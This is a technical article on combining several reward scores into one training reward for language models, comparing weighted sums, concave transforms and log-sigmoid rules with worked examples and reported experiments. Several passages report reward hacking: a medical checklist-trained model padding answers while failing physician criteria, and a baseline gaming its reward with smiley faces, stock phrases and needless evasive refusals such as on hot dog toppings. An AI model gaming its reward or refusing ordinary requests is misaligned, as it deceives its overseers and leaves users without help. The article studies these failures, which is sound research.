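# Concave, logarithmic and multiplicative aggregation of reward scores in language model training

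## Reward scores, weighted sums and what the optimizer does with them

Reward aggregation is the step in language model training that turns several scores for one output into a single number. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it so that its answers score well on criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness or factual accuracy. Each criterion has its own score, called a reward component. The training algorithm can maximize only one number, so a function called the aggregation rule combines the components. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. Alternatives apply a concave function, such as the logarithm, to each score before adding, or multiply the scores together. They are meant to favor outputs that are adequate on every criterion over outputs that are excellent on one and poor on another.

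### Reward models

Many components come from a reward model, a neural network that scores an output given its prompt. It is usually a language model with one extra layer that produces a single number. It is trained on comparisons in which a person or another model sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one.

The fit rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It sets the probability that output y1 beats output y2 at

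p(y1 beats y2) = σ(r1 − r2),

where r1 and r2 are the scores of the two outputs and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of 4.6 units gives 99%. In the standard procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the chosen answer and r_l that of the rejected one. The loss is large wherever the network scores the rejected answer well above the chosen one.

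This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. Adding a constant C to every score for a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, since (r1 + C) − (r2 + C) = r1 − r2. The constant can differ between prompts, for example 100 for one and −7 for another. The predicted probabilities stay the same, so the data cannot determine C. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the zero level of the score as arbitrary for each prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt may therefore belong to a worse answer than a score of −1 on another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each of their reward models so that the starting model's outputs had an average score of zero, but this fixes only one overall constant, not the separate constant for each prompt.

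Reward scores have no fixed zero, but this does not affect a weighted sum, because adding a constant to the score of every output for a prompt does not change which output ranks first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any non-linear transformation is sensitive to this unknown constant. They therefore subtract a reference score, r_ref, from each score r before applying the log-sigmoid, which gives log σ(r − r_ref). The reference score is that of an output taken as good enough for the prompt.

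Some components do have a meaningful zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a reasoning model partly on rules that check the final answer and its format, and trained its safety scorer on individual answers labeled safe or unsafe. Rubrics, checklists that a judge model applies to an answer, can also supply such scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which the score for each criterion is the log-probability that the judge answers "Yes" minus the log-probability that it answers "No", so zero separates a pass from a fail.

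### The weighted sum

With n components the weighted sum is

R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + … + wn·rn,

with weights of zero or more. Its trade-off rate, meaning how much of one component the rule gives up for one more unit of another, is the same everywhere. If w1 is 2 and w2 is 1, one unit of the first component is worth two units of the second, whether the second stands at +5 or at −5. This permits compensation: a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another, however low it is.

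The weighted sum is common because it is simple. DeepSeek-AI added the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight, and later added a reward for keeping to one language. Wang and colleagues used w times helpfulness plus (1 − w) times harmlessness as their baseline, and tried values of w from 0.1 to 0.9. In November 2026, Fan and colleagues still described adding or averaging the raw scores as the default for rubrics.

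A criterion's influence on the reward depends on more than its weight. Fan and colleagues measured, for each criterion, the gap between the judge's average score on answers that satisfy it and on answers that do not. A criterion with weight w and gap Δ contributes w·Δ to the expected reward, so equally weighted criteria have unequal influence when their gaps differ. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gaps on one dataset averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gap, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores.

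### Three ways to optimize a reward

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for a prompt and returns the one with the highest aggregated reward, without changing the model itself. Because only the ranking of the outputs matters, applying an increasing concave function to the final total does not affect which one is returned, but applying it to each component before adding them can. A larger n means stronger selection, which researchers often express as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an example where the gap between this formula and the true divergence can be arbitrarily large. If a model always produces the same answer, for instance, the true divergence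 is zero for any n, while the formula's value grows with n.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. Write π0 for the starting model's probability distribution over outputs and π for the trained model's distribution, often called its policy. Training then maximizes the average aggregated reward u minus a KL penalty, which is γ times the KL divergence of π from π0. The ideal solution has a closed form:

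π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(u(y)/γ).

The optimal policy's probability for each output is the old probability multiplied by exp(u/γ), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With γ = 1, a lead of two units multiplies an output's odds relative to its rival by about 7.4. With γ = 0.5, the same lead multiplies them by about 55, so a weaker penalty gives the reward more influence. A constant added for one prompt multiplies every output's probability by the same factor, and the rescaling removes it. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy. The rescaling needs a sum over all possible outputs, which takes a lot of computation to estimate, so in practice an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approaches the solution in small steps.

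Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper relative of PPO. For each prompt it samples a group of outputs, 64 in that work and 16 in DeepSeek-R1, and computes for output i an advantage

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with a negative one. The KL penalty is added to the training loss rather than the reward. Subtracting the mean removes any constant specific to the prompt, which suits Bradley–Terry scores. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the overall scale, which loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one output passes neither test and the other passes one, the advantages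 are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second output passes both tests. The paper's method normalizes each reward separately within the group before adding them, which keeps these two cases distinct.

### An acceptable output that no weights select

Suppose a model can give three outputs to a prompt, and two reward components score each output. Take zero as the reference score for both components, so that an output is acceptable when neither of its scores is negative. Output A scores (6, −2), output B scores (−2, 6) and output C scores (1.5, 1.5), so only C is acceptable. The totals under several pairs of weights are as follows.

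| Weight on criterion 1 | Weight on criterion 2 | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 6 | 1.5 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | A and B tie |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 1.5 | A |

No other choice of non-negative weights makes C score highest. A's total is 6·w1 − 2·w2 and B's is −2·w1 + 6·w2, so their average is 2·(w1 + w2), and the better of the two scores at least that much. C scores 1.5·(w1 + w2), which is less unless both weights are zero. C beats A if the first criterion has less than 43.75% of the total weight, and beats B if the second does, but both can't be below 43.75% because the two shares add up to 100%.

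All three optimizers act on this ranking. The results below use equal weights of 0.5. Best-of-n returns A or B whenever either is among the samples. Under the KL-penalized solution, with equal starting probabilities, C's probability falls from 33% to 23% at γ = 1 and to 6% at γ = 0.25. In a GRPO group of these three outputs, the advantages are about +0.58 for A, +0.58 for B and −1.15 for C, so training discourages only C, the one acceptable output. Normalizing each component separately does not solve the problem, because within one group it amounts to another choice of positive weights.

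The Pareto front is the set of options for which no other option is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A, B and C are all on it, but C lies below the straight line from A to B. Maximizing a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line outward for as long as it still touches an option. Whatever the weights, the line passes C before its last contact, which is with A, B or both. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) gives the general result that when the front is concave like this, weighted sums reach only the extreme solutions. *ParetoHqD* (2025) and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) raise the same limitation for language models. The limitation applies only to certain sets of outputs. If C had scored (2.5, 2.5), equal weights would have selected it.

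A trained model gives a distribution of outputs, which complicates the comparison. A model that answers with A half the time and B the other half averages 2 on each criterion, which is higher than C's score on both. But each of its answers fails one criterion, so its joint success rate, the share of outputs that pass the threshold on every criterion, is zero. A model that always answers with C has a joint success rate of 100%. Whether C is the right choice therefore depends on whether the aim concerns each answer or the average over many. For harmlessness, it is hard to see how a very safe answer to one user makes up for a dangerous answer to another.

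The same problem arises in less extreme cases. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats its reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties with an answer that does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. Both answers total 4.39 on the Bradley–Terry scale, so an unweighted sum scores them equally. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) gives a safety example in which two responses have the same total, although one is beyond the threshold for dangerous harm.

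Training can find such compensation without anyone intending it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO on weighted checklists for medical questions. Its score on the kind of checklist that training rewards rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the key decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. The paper's explanation is that a reminder to drink water and a correct decision about urgency can earn the same reward, but the reminder is far easier to produce. A language model graded the answers, so these figures are not clinical trial results, but two judge models that saw no checklist also preferred the untrained model in medicine,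 in 66% and 94% of pairs. Both judges strongly preferred the trained model in writing tasks, so a weighted sum does not do this damage everywhere. It also explains only part of the damage in medicine, since grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered about a third of the loss.

Changing how the objectives are combined may not be enough either. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models for accuracy, brevity and clarity on mathematics problems with nine established methods, including the weighted sum. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine improved brevity and clarity but reduced accuracy, and the ninth failed to learn. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the weighted sum showed this pattern. They attribute the pattern to covariance. In a small training step, a component's score rises if outputs with a higher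 aggregated reward also tend to score higher on that component, and falls if they tend to score lower. An easy component can dominate the total while a harder one fails to improve.

The example has so far assumed correct scores, but learned scores are often wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and a reward model fitted to such labels can repeat the mistake. Overoptimization is training that keeps raising the reward score while quality, as measured by a separate judge, falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that the less comparison data there is behind a reward model, the less far training can move from the starting model before it risks overoptimization. DeepSeek-AI used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the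 final stage of training, because it had found that longer use could lead the model to exploit them. Any replacement for the weighted sum should therefore be judged by whether it makes the optimizer choose C, and whether it still does so when some of the scores are wrong.

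## Diminishing returns: curving each score before adding

One way to make the optimizer choose C is to pass each reward component through a function before adding:

R = f1(r1) + f2(r2) + … + fn(rn).

Each f_i is a concave transform, an increasing function in which each extra unit of score adds less than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns. If every f_i is a straight line, f_i(r_i) = w_i·r_i, the rule reduces to the weighted sum.

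### How the trade-off rate changes

The slope f_i'(r_i) is the gain in reward per unit when component i rises slightly. If component i changes by dr_i and component j by dr_j, the total changes by

f_i'(r_i)·dr_i + f_j'(r_j)·dr_j.

The reward stays the same when this sum is zero, which gives

−dr_j / dr_i = f_i'(r_i) / f_j'(r_j).

This ratio is the trade-off rate, in units of component j per unit of component i. For the weighted sum it is always w_i/w_j. Under a concave transform the slope falls as the score rises, so the ratio grows when component i gets worse or component j improves. If both components go through the same transform, the reward favors improving whichever has the lower score.

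The function f(r) = −e^(−r) shows how strong this effect can be. Its slope is e^(−r), so the trade-off rate is e^(r_j − r_i). When two scores are equal, they trade one for one. At output A, which scores (6, −2), one more unit of the second component is worth e^8, or about 2,981, units of the first. That rate holds only for very small changes and drops quickly as the second score rises. The totals are −7.39 each for A and B and −0.45 for C, so C ranks first.

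Concavity alone does not guarantee this result. C scores (1.5, 1.5), below the midpoint of A and B, (2, 2), so the curve has to bend enough to make up the difference. If a developer divides every score by 20 before applying the same function, the totals become −1.846 for A and −1.855 for C, and A and B win again, because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. Multiplying all scores by the same positive factor can therefore change the ranking under a curved sum, though it never does under a weighted sum.

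A criterion's influence also depends on the zero point of its score. Adding 3 to a score multiplies e^(−r) by e^(−3), which cuts that criterion's influence by a factor of about 20. Bradley–Terry scores include an unknown constant, so without a reference score the criteria would get arbitrary weights that differ from prompt to prompt.

A function can also flatten at the top without being concave. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) applies the logistic function to the difference between a score and a reference score. The result is steepest at the reference and flattens in both directions. When the difference falls from 0 to −3, the result drops by 0.453, but a further fall to −6 lowers it by only 0.045. This helps stabilize training on a single reward, which is its purpose there. It would be less suitable for combining criteria, because a severe failure would lower the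 total hardly more than a moderate one. The log-sigmoid transform, which takes the logarithm of the logistic function, is concave everywhere.

### Additive separability

Curving the scores removes the constant trade-off rate of the weighted sum, but the total is still additively separable, meaning that each component's contribution does not depend on the other components. Raising helpfulness from 1 to 2 adds f(2) − f(1) to the reward, whether harmlessness is 5 or −50. A logical AND, by contrast, would give no credit for extra helpfulness to an answer that fails on harmlessness.

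The difference shows up in averages over many prompts. Suppose one model's answers score (5, 5) on half of the prompts and (−1, −1) on the other half. A second model's answers score (5, −1) on half and (−1, 5) on the rest. With a pass mark of zero on both criteria, the first model has a joint success rate of 50% and the second has a rate of zero. Yet both have the same average reward,

½·[f1(5) + f1(−1) + f2(5) + f2(−1)],

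whatever the two functions are. The average of a sum depends on how often each score occurs, not on which scores occur together. To prefer the first model, a rule needs some interaction between the components, as when it multiplies them.

The curves can still rank C first when an optimizer chooses between answers to one prompt. The limitation is in how the rule scores a model whose failures are spread over many answers.

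### Exponential and logarithmic rules for multi-objective agents

Research on agents with several objectives used such transforms before the recent work on language models. Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, describe a rule that Rolf introduced in 2020 under the name Multi-Objective Reward Exponentials (MORE). It sets the value of a course of action at

V = −[exp(−V1) + exp(−V2) + … + exp(−Vn)],

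where V_k is the expected total of future rewards on objective k, with later rewards discounted. Their argument for it is that an agent can do well only by achieving all objectives in a balanced way, whereas under a linear rule one achievement can replace another.

An extended version subtracts a constant c_k from V_k to give an objective priority. With c_k = 5, the agent has to build up a reward of 5 on that objective before the others become equally important. Subtracting 5 multiplies the objective's exponential term by e^5, or about 148.

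Al-Husaini and Rolf tested the extended rule in small grid worlds, where an agent had to maintain its energy and physical health while a curiosity reward encouraged it to explore. Over ten runs of 100,000 steps in each setting, the exponential agent explored robustly and still met its other needs. The agent that used a weighted sum explored too much and took unnecessary risks. The designers specified these rewards directly, so the experiment did not test what happens when a learned score is wrong.

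The MORE rule curves expected totals rather than the scores of single outputs, which can change which behavior ranks highest. An even mixture of A and B averages (2, 2). Curving those averages gives the mixture −0.27, which is higher than C's −0.45. Curving each output's scores before averaging gives the mixture −7.39, so C ranks higher. If every output has to be acceptable, the curve should be applied to each output.

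Curving averages also makes training harder. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that applying a non-linear function to an unbiased estimate of the averages still produces a biased estimate of the gradient, the direction in which training should adjust the model. Curving each output's scores before adding them avoids this problem, because the result is an ordinary reward.

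*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that non-linear combinations consistently degraded performance in PPO. It attributes this to a conflict with clipping, PPO's limit on how much one update can gain from changing an action's probability. However, those experiments included non-linear combinations of the objectives' separate training losses. Transforming the reward leaves the form of PPO's loss unchanged, so the finding may not apply there.

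The exponential rule is closely related to a soft minimum, a smooth function that stays near the lowest of several values. Taking −log of the sum of the exponentials gives a soft minimum without changing the ranking. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses a soft minimum to combine rewards for language models, and shows that it is locally close to the mean reward minus a penalty for variance between the objectives.

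A drawback of −e^(−r) is that it hardly responds to gains once a score is well above zero. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, proposed a split transform that uses a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses. They knew of no earlier use of such a function in AI decision-making. In a form that passes through the origin, it is

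- f(r) = ln(r + 1) for r above zero
- f(r) = 1 − e^(−r) for r at or below zero.

The two pieces meet with a slope of 1. From there, each additional unit of loss subtracts more than the one before, while each additional unit of gain still adds to the score, but by less. Output A gets −4.44 and C gets 1.83.

The exponential part could cause trouble with reward models, whose scores have no lower limit. A score of −10 becomes about −22,000. In a GRPO group, one such output would dominate the standard deviation, and the differences between the other outputs' advantages would almost disappear.

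### The Inada Reward Transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied a similar transform to language model training in January 2025 and presented it at the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop in May 2026. They started from the Inada conditions, economic assumptions about how satisfaction depends on consumption. Under these conditions, more of a good always adds satisfaction, but each further unit adds less. The added satisfaction per unit approaches zero as consumption grows without limit, and infinity as consumption approaches zero.

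The constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function, a standard utility function in economics, has these properties for any γ above zero. For an amount x it is

u(x) = (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln x when γ = 1.

The Inada Reward Transformation (IRT) uses this function above a threshold and a straight line below it:

- IRT(r) = u(r − τ + 1) if r > τ
- IRT(r) = β·(r − τ) if r ≤ τ.

The threshold τ is the score that counts as satisfactory. The penalty slope β sets the penalty for each unit below it. The curvature γ, which is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty here, controls how quickly further gains lose value above the threshold. In that region the slope is (r − τ + 1)^(−γ), which starts at 1 and falls. The transform is concave only if β is at least 1, since otherwise the slope would increase at the threshold.

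When β = 1 and γ = 0, the transform only subtracts τ. The totals below are for the three outputs, with τ = 0 and both components transformed.

| Version | β | γ | Total for A and B | Total for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Steeper penalty only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Curvature only | 1 | 1 | −0.05 | 1.83 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | −2.05 | 1.83 |

In the last row, A scores ln 7 + 2·(−2) = −2.05 and C scores 2·ln 2.5 = 1.83. Either change alone puts C first in this example. With both, the trade-off rate at A is 14 units of the first component for one of the second. If each transformed score has a weight of 0.5 and the KL penalty has a strength of 1, C's probability rises from 33% to 78%, whereas under the weighted sum it falls to 23%.

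Despite its name, the transform does not satisfy the last Inada condition. It adds 1 inside the function, so it uses the CRRA curve only from x = 1 upward, where the slope is never more than 1. Below the threshold the slope is β, which is finite. A finite slope is practical because an infinite one would need a lowest possible score, which reward models do not have. But it also means that a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another. With β = 2 and γ = 1, an output with −2 on the second criterion would still beat C if its first score exceeded about 340.

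That is far outside the range in the example, and a larger γ would rule it out. For γ above 1, u(x) cannot exceed 1/(γ − 1), which limits how much one criterion can contribute. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report results only for γ = 0 and γ = 1, neither of which sets such a limit.

Because the rule is a straight line below the threshold, it is a weighted sum again among outputs that are at or below the threshold on every criterion. With β = 2 for both components, (−4, 0) and (−2, −2) each total −8. For these outputs, the rule therefore keeps one of the two faults that Maura-Rivero and colleagues find in linear aggregation, which is that it doesn't adequately separate one extremely low score from several mildly low ones. The split transform of Smith and colleagues does separate the two outputs, scoring them −53.6 and −12.8. It is identical to the IRT with γ = 1 and τ = 0 above zero and differs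 only below zero.

The choice of threshold is a particular problem for Bradley–Terry scores, which include an unknown constant for each prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues choose one threshold τ by experiment and use it for all prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues use a separate reference score for each prompt. With a single τ, an answer may fall below the threshold because of its prompt's constant rather than its quality.

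### Training results for the Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the transform on Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They also built two reward models from Gemma 2B, fitted to Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained the model for 20,000 steps with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, and a KL penalty. They transformed only the harmlessness score and added the helpfulness score unchanged. For the baseline, they trained a model on the plain sum of the two scores. A larger model, Gemma 2 27B, compared the two trained models' answers on about 2,000 test prompts for each criterion.

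The combination β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0 was selected because it had the highest average win rate of the 24 tried on validation data. On the test data, this model had a win rate of 0.75 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness. These rates leave out ties, which made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons. The judge preferred the transformed model's answer in about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and the baseline's in about 11%. Counting each tie as half a win gives preference rates of 0.61 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness.

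The win rates measure improvement over a fairly weak baseline, a model that had already learned to exploit its reward scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that it did this with smiley faces, stock phrases such as "I hope this helps!" and evasive statements. When a user asked about hot dog toppings, for example, it replied that it was an AI language model and not a doctor.

The table shows the paper's test results for ablations that each remove one part of the transform to find out which part mattered. It also includes other settings from the paper's search. In the last four rows, the formula only adds a constant to one of the scores.

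| Change to the reward | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness: β = 2, γ = 1 (selected) | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Harmlessness: β = 1, γ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Harmlessness: β = 3, γ = 1 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness: β = 2, γ = 0 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Harmlessness: β = 3, γ = 0 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Harmlessness: add 10 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Harmlessness: add 1 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Harmlessness: subtract 5 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
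| Helpfulness: add 3 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

The steeper penalty seems to matter more than the curvature. Removing the curvature (γ = 0) lowers the harmlessness win rate by 0.10 and raises the helpfulness win rate by 0.08. If ties count as half a win, the average over the two criteria is slightly better without the curvature, at 0.58 against 0.565. Removing the steeper penalty (β = 1) lowers the helpfulness win rate to 0.07, because the model gives evasive answers. Maura-Rivero and colleagues conclude that β is more central.

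But the formula does not explain this pattern. With β = 1 and γ = 1, an extra unit of harmlessness is never worth more than in the baseline, and above the threshold it is worth less. This should make the model less evasive, but it became far more so. Raising β makes the penalty steeper, which should increase harmlessness, but at γ = 1 the harmlessness win rate fell from 0.88 to 0.75 and then to 0.59 as β rose from 1 to 3. At γ = 0, raising β from 2 to 3 reduced it from 0.65 to 0.25.

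The rows with added constants suggest why. Adding a constant does not change which policy is optimal, so these runs should have matched the baseline, with win rates near 0.5. Instead, their harmlessness win rates ranged from 0.47 to 0.75 and their helpfulness win rates from 0.51 to 0.67. Adding 3 to every helpfulness score produced 0.75 and 0.52, the same as the selected transform. The two runs also matched on the validation data, at 0.77 and 0.51, but their shares of ties differed, so they were not the same model.

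Part of this variation may come from the training algorithm, REINFORCE with a second network that learns to predict the reward. Adding a constant to the reward makes this network's early predictions wrong until it adapts. The rest may be chance differences between training runs. The reported standard errors of about 0.01 are the size expected from the number of test prompts alone, and the tables give a single result for each setting. Testing the same trained model on new prompts does not correct for a lucky training run.

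The experiment therefore shows that one model trained with the transform beat a weak baseline, but not that diminishing returns were the cause. A constant alone can move the results by as much as the effects of β and γ differ, so those effects cannot be separated. The obvious next step is to repeat each setting with several random seeds. The paper notes that the results are sensitive to the choice of parameters, and that it tested only a 2-billion-parameter model.

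Maura-Rivero and colleagues define a more symmetrical rule that transforms every component, but they report results only for transforming harmlessness or helpfulness alone. When helpfulness stays linear, its returns don't diminish, so below the harmlessness threshold, two more units of helpfulness always make up for the loss of one unit of harmlessness. If the first component is helpfulness, the selected setting gives C a total of 2.42 and A a total of 2, so C still wins. Raising A's helpfulness from 6 to 6.5 would put A, the harmful answer, first.

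## The log-sigmoid transform and the probability that every criterion is met

Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose the shape of their curve by trying 24 settings. Wang and colleagues had earlier derived a curve from a stated goal. After training, the model should write as the starting model would if someone threw away every output that was not good on all criteria. This goal leads to the rule

R = log σ(r1 − r1,ref) + log σ(r2 − r2,ref) + … + log σ(rn − rn,ref),

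where ri,ref is the reference score for criterion i. If the derivation holds, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the output is good on every criterion, and for this reason Wang and colleagues describe the sum as a logical AND. The derivation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model fits, that an output is good if it beats the reference, that judgments on different criteria are independent, and that training reaches its ideal solution.

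### Deriving the rule

Take one prompt, and let G be 1 if an output is good and 0 if it is not. Judges can disagree, so each output y has a probability p(G = 1 | y). The target is the starting model's distribution conditional on G = 1, which by Bayes' rule is

π_target(y) ∝ π0(y)·p(G = 1 | y).

This works like a filter in which the starting model writes an output and a judge decides whether to keep it. An output with an 80% chance of approval is kept twice as often as one with a 40% chance. Wang and colleagues control the strength of the filter by raising the probability of approval to the power 1/γ. Setting γ = 1/2 squares the probability, as if two independent judges both had to approve.

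Next they compare the target with the ideal solution of KL-penalized training, π(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(u(y)/γ). The two are the same if

u(y) = log p(G = 1 | y),

because exp(log p/γ) equals p^(1/γ). Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, had described the ideal solution as a Bayesian update, in which the starting model is the prior and the exponentiated reward is the evidence. Wang and colleagues use the same relation in reverse, starting from the evidence they want and solving for the reward.

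The probability p that an output is good has to be computed from a reward model's score r. If the model was trained on single outputs labeled good or bad, r is the log-odds that the output is good, so p = σ(r) and no reference is needed. Only differences between Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful, so Wang and colleagues call an output good if a judge would prefer it to a reference output for the same prompt, which gives p = σ(r − r_ref).

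When there are several criteria, the output must be good on all of them. If the judgments are independent given the prompt and the output, the probability that every criterion is met is the product of the separate probabilities, p1·p2·…·pn. The logarithm of this product is the sum above.

In the running example, the reference scores are zero. Output A scores (6, −2), which gives probabilities of 0.998 and 0.119 and a product of 0.119. B has the same product. C scores (1.5, 1.5), so its product is 0.818², or 0.668. With γ = 1 and equal starting probabilities for the three outputs, the probability of producing C rises from 33% to 74%. An unweighted sum of the raw scores would cut it to 16%.

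### Odds and probabilities

Wang and colleagues compare two answers, one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 and the other with 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw reward scores add up to the same total, but the totals differ after the log-sigmoid transform.

| Probabilities | Odds | Product of odds | Product of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 9 and 9 | 81 | 0.81 |
| 0.45 and 0.99 | 0.818 and 99 | 81 | 0.4455 |

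The difference r − r_ref is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so adding raw scores multiplies the odds. The product is 81 for both outputs, so training on the raw sum doesn't change their relative probability. Adding the transformed scores multiplies the probabilities instead. With γ = 1, this favors the first output by 0.81 to 0.4455, about 1.8 to 1.

Odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. When the chance of beating the reference rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the odds grow about tenfold, from 99 to 999, but the probability grows by only about 1%. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such outputs apart. If it can't, training on a sum of the raw scores would change the model substantially in response to noise.

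The upper limit also restricts compensation. Under a raw sum, an output with a 1% chance on one criterion can still reach odds of 81 if its chance on the other is about 0.9999. A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so this output's product can't exceed 0.01. Similarly, an output with −2 on the second criterion can't overtake C, however high its first score is, because its product stays below 0.12. Under the Inada transformation with γ = 1, a high enough first score would let it overtake C.

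The slope of log σ(r − r_ref) is 1 − p, so the trade-off rate is

(1 − p_i)/(1 − p_j).

| Score minus reference | p | Log-sigmoid value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | −6.00 | 0.998 |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

At output A, one more unit of the second component is worth about 356 units of the first.

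### Whether Bradley–Terry scores give probabilities

The rule treats σ(r − r_ref) as a real probability. This is right only if a single score per output explains people's choices and the size of the difference between two outputs' scores matches how often people prefer one to the other.

If each item has a single score, the log-odds of the comparisons around any loop, such as A against B, B against C and C against A, must add up to zero. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested this on 15,001 votes between 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. Loops that did not add up to zero accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, against 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). No set of single scores for the models fits these votes exactly, but the best set loses only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. The evidence was weaker (p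 = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half wins. The votes pool many prompts and users, so the test applies to one score per model, and scores for individual answers could fit better or worse.

Xing's other concern is more serious for safety criteria. Judges may split evenly because two answers are equally good, or because one has a flaw that is hard to notice. A Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in score. Xing represents attention as a number that multiplies the true difference. Suppose an answer is 3 units worse than the reference. A careful judge would prefer it only 5% of the time, but hurried judges who notice a fifth of the difference would prefer it 35% of the time. The log-sigmoid value is then −1.04 when it should be −3.05, so the penalty for a hidden danger is about a third of what it should be. Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking. Xing constructs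 a case with three items in which the majority is right in every pair, yet the fitted scores put the second-best item first.

The probability also depends on who judges. In a perceptual experiment that Xing reanalyzed, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Depending on the person, a one-unit difference changed the log-odds by 0.45 to 2.70, which corresponds to choosing the better bar between 61% and 94% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that annotators have different preferences, and that choices between pairs do not reveal which kinds of annotator a dataset contains. A fitted probability is then an average over groups that may disagree strongly. Labels from language models have similar problems. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found across seven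 models and four tasks that a mixture of orderings often explained inconsistent choices better than a single ordering.

Scores that rank outputs correctly can still give the wrong probabilities. Platt scaling is a common fix that chooses a and b so that σ(a·r + b) matches observed outcomes. *WildReward* (2026) applied this kind of fit to score differences on half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. The average gap between predicted confidence and actual accuracy was 2.76% for its own reward model and 8.81% for an older one, ArmoRM. Calibration can therefore be good on a fixed dataset. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative-writing prompt, which a single fit for all prompts can't capture. The fit also goes out of date during training as the model's outputs change.

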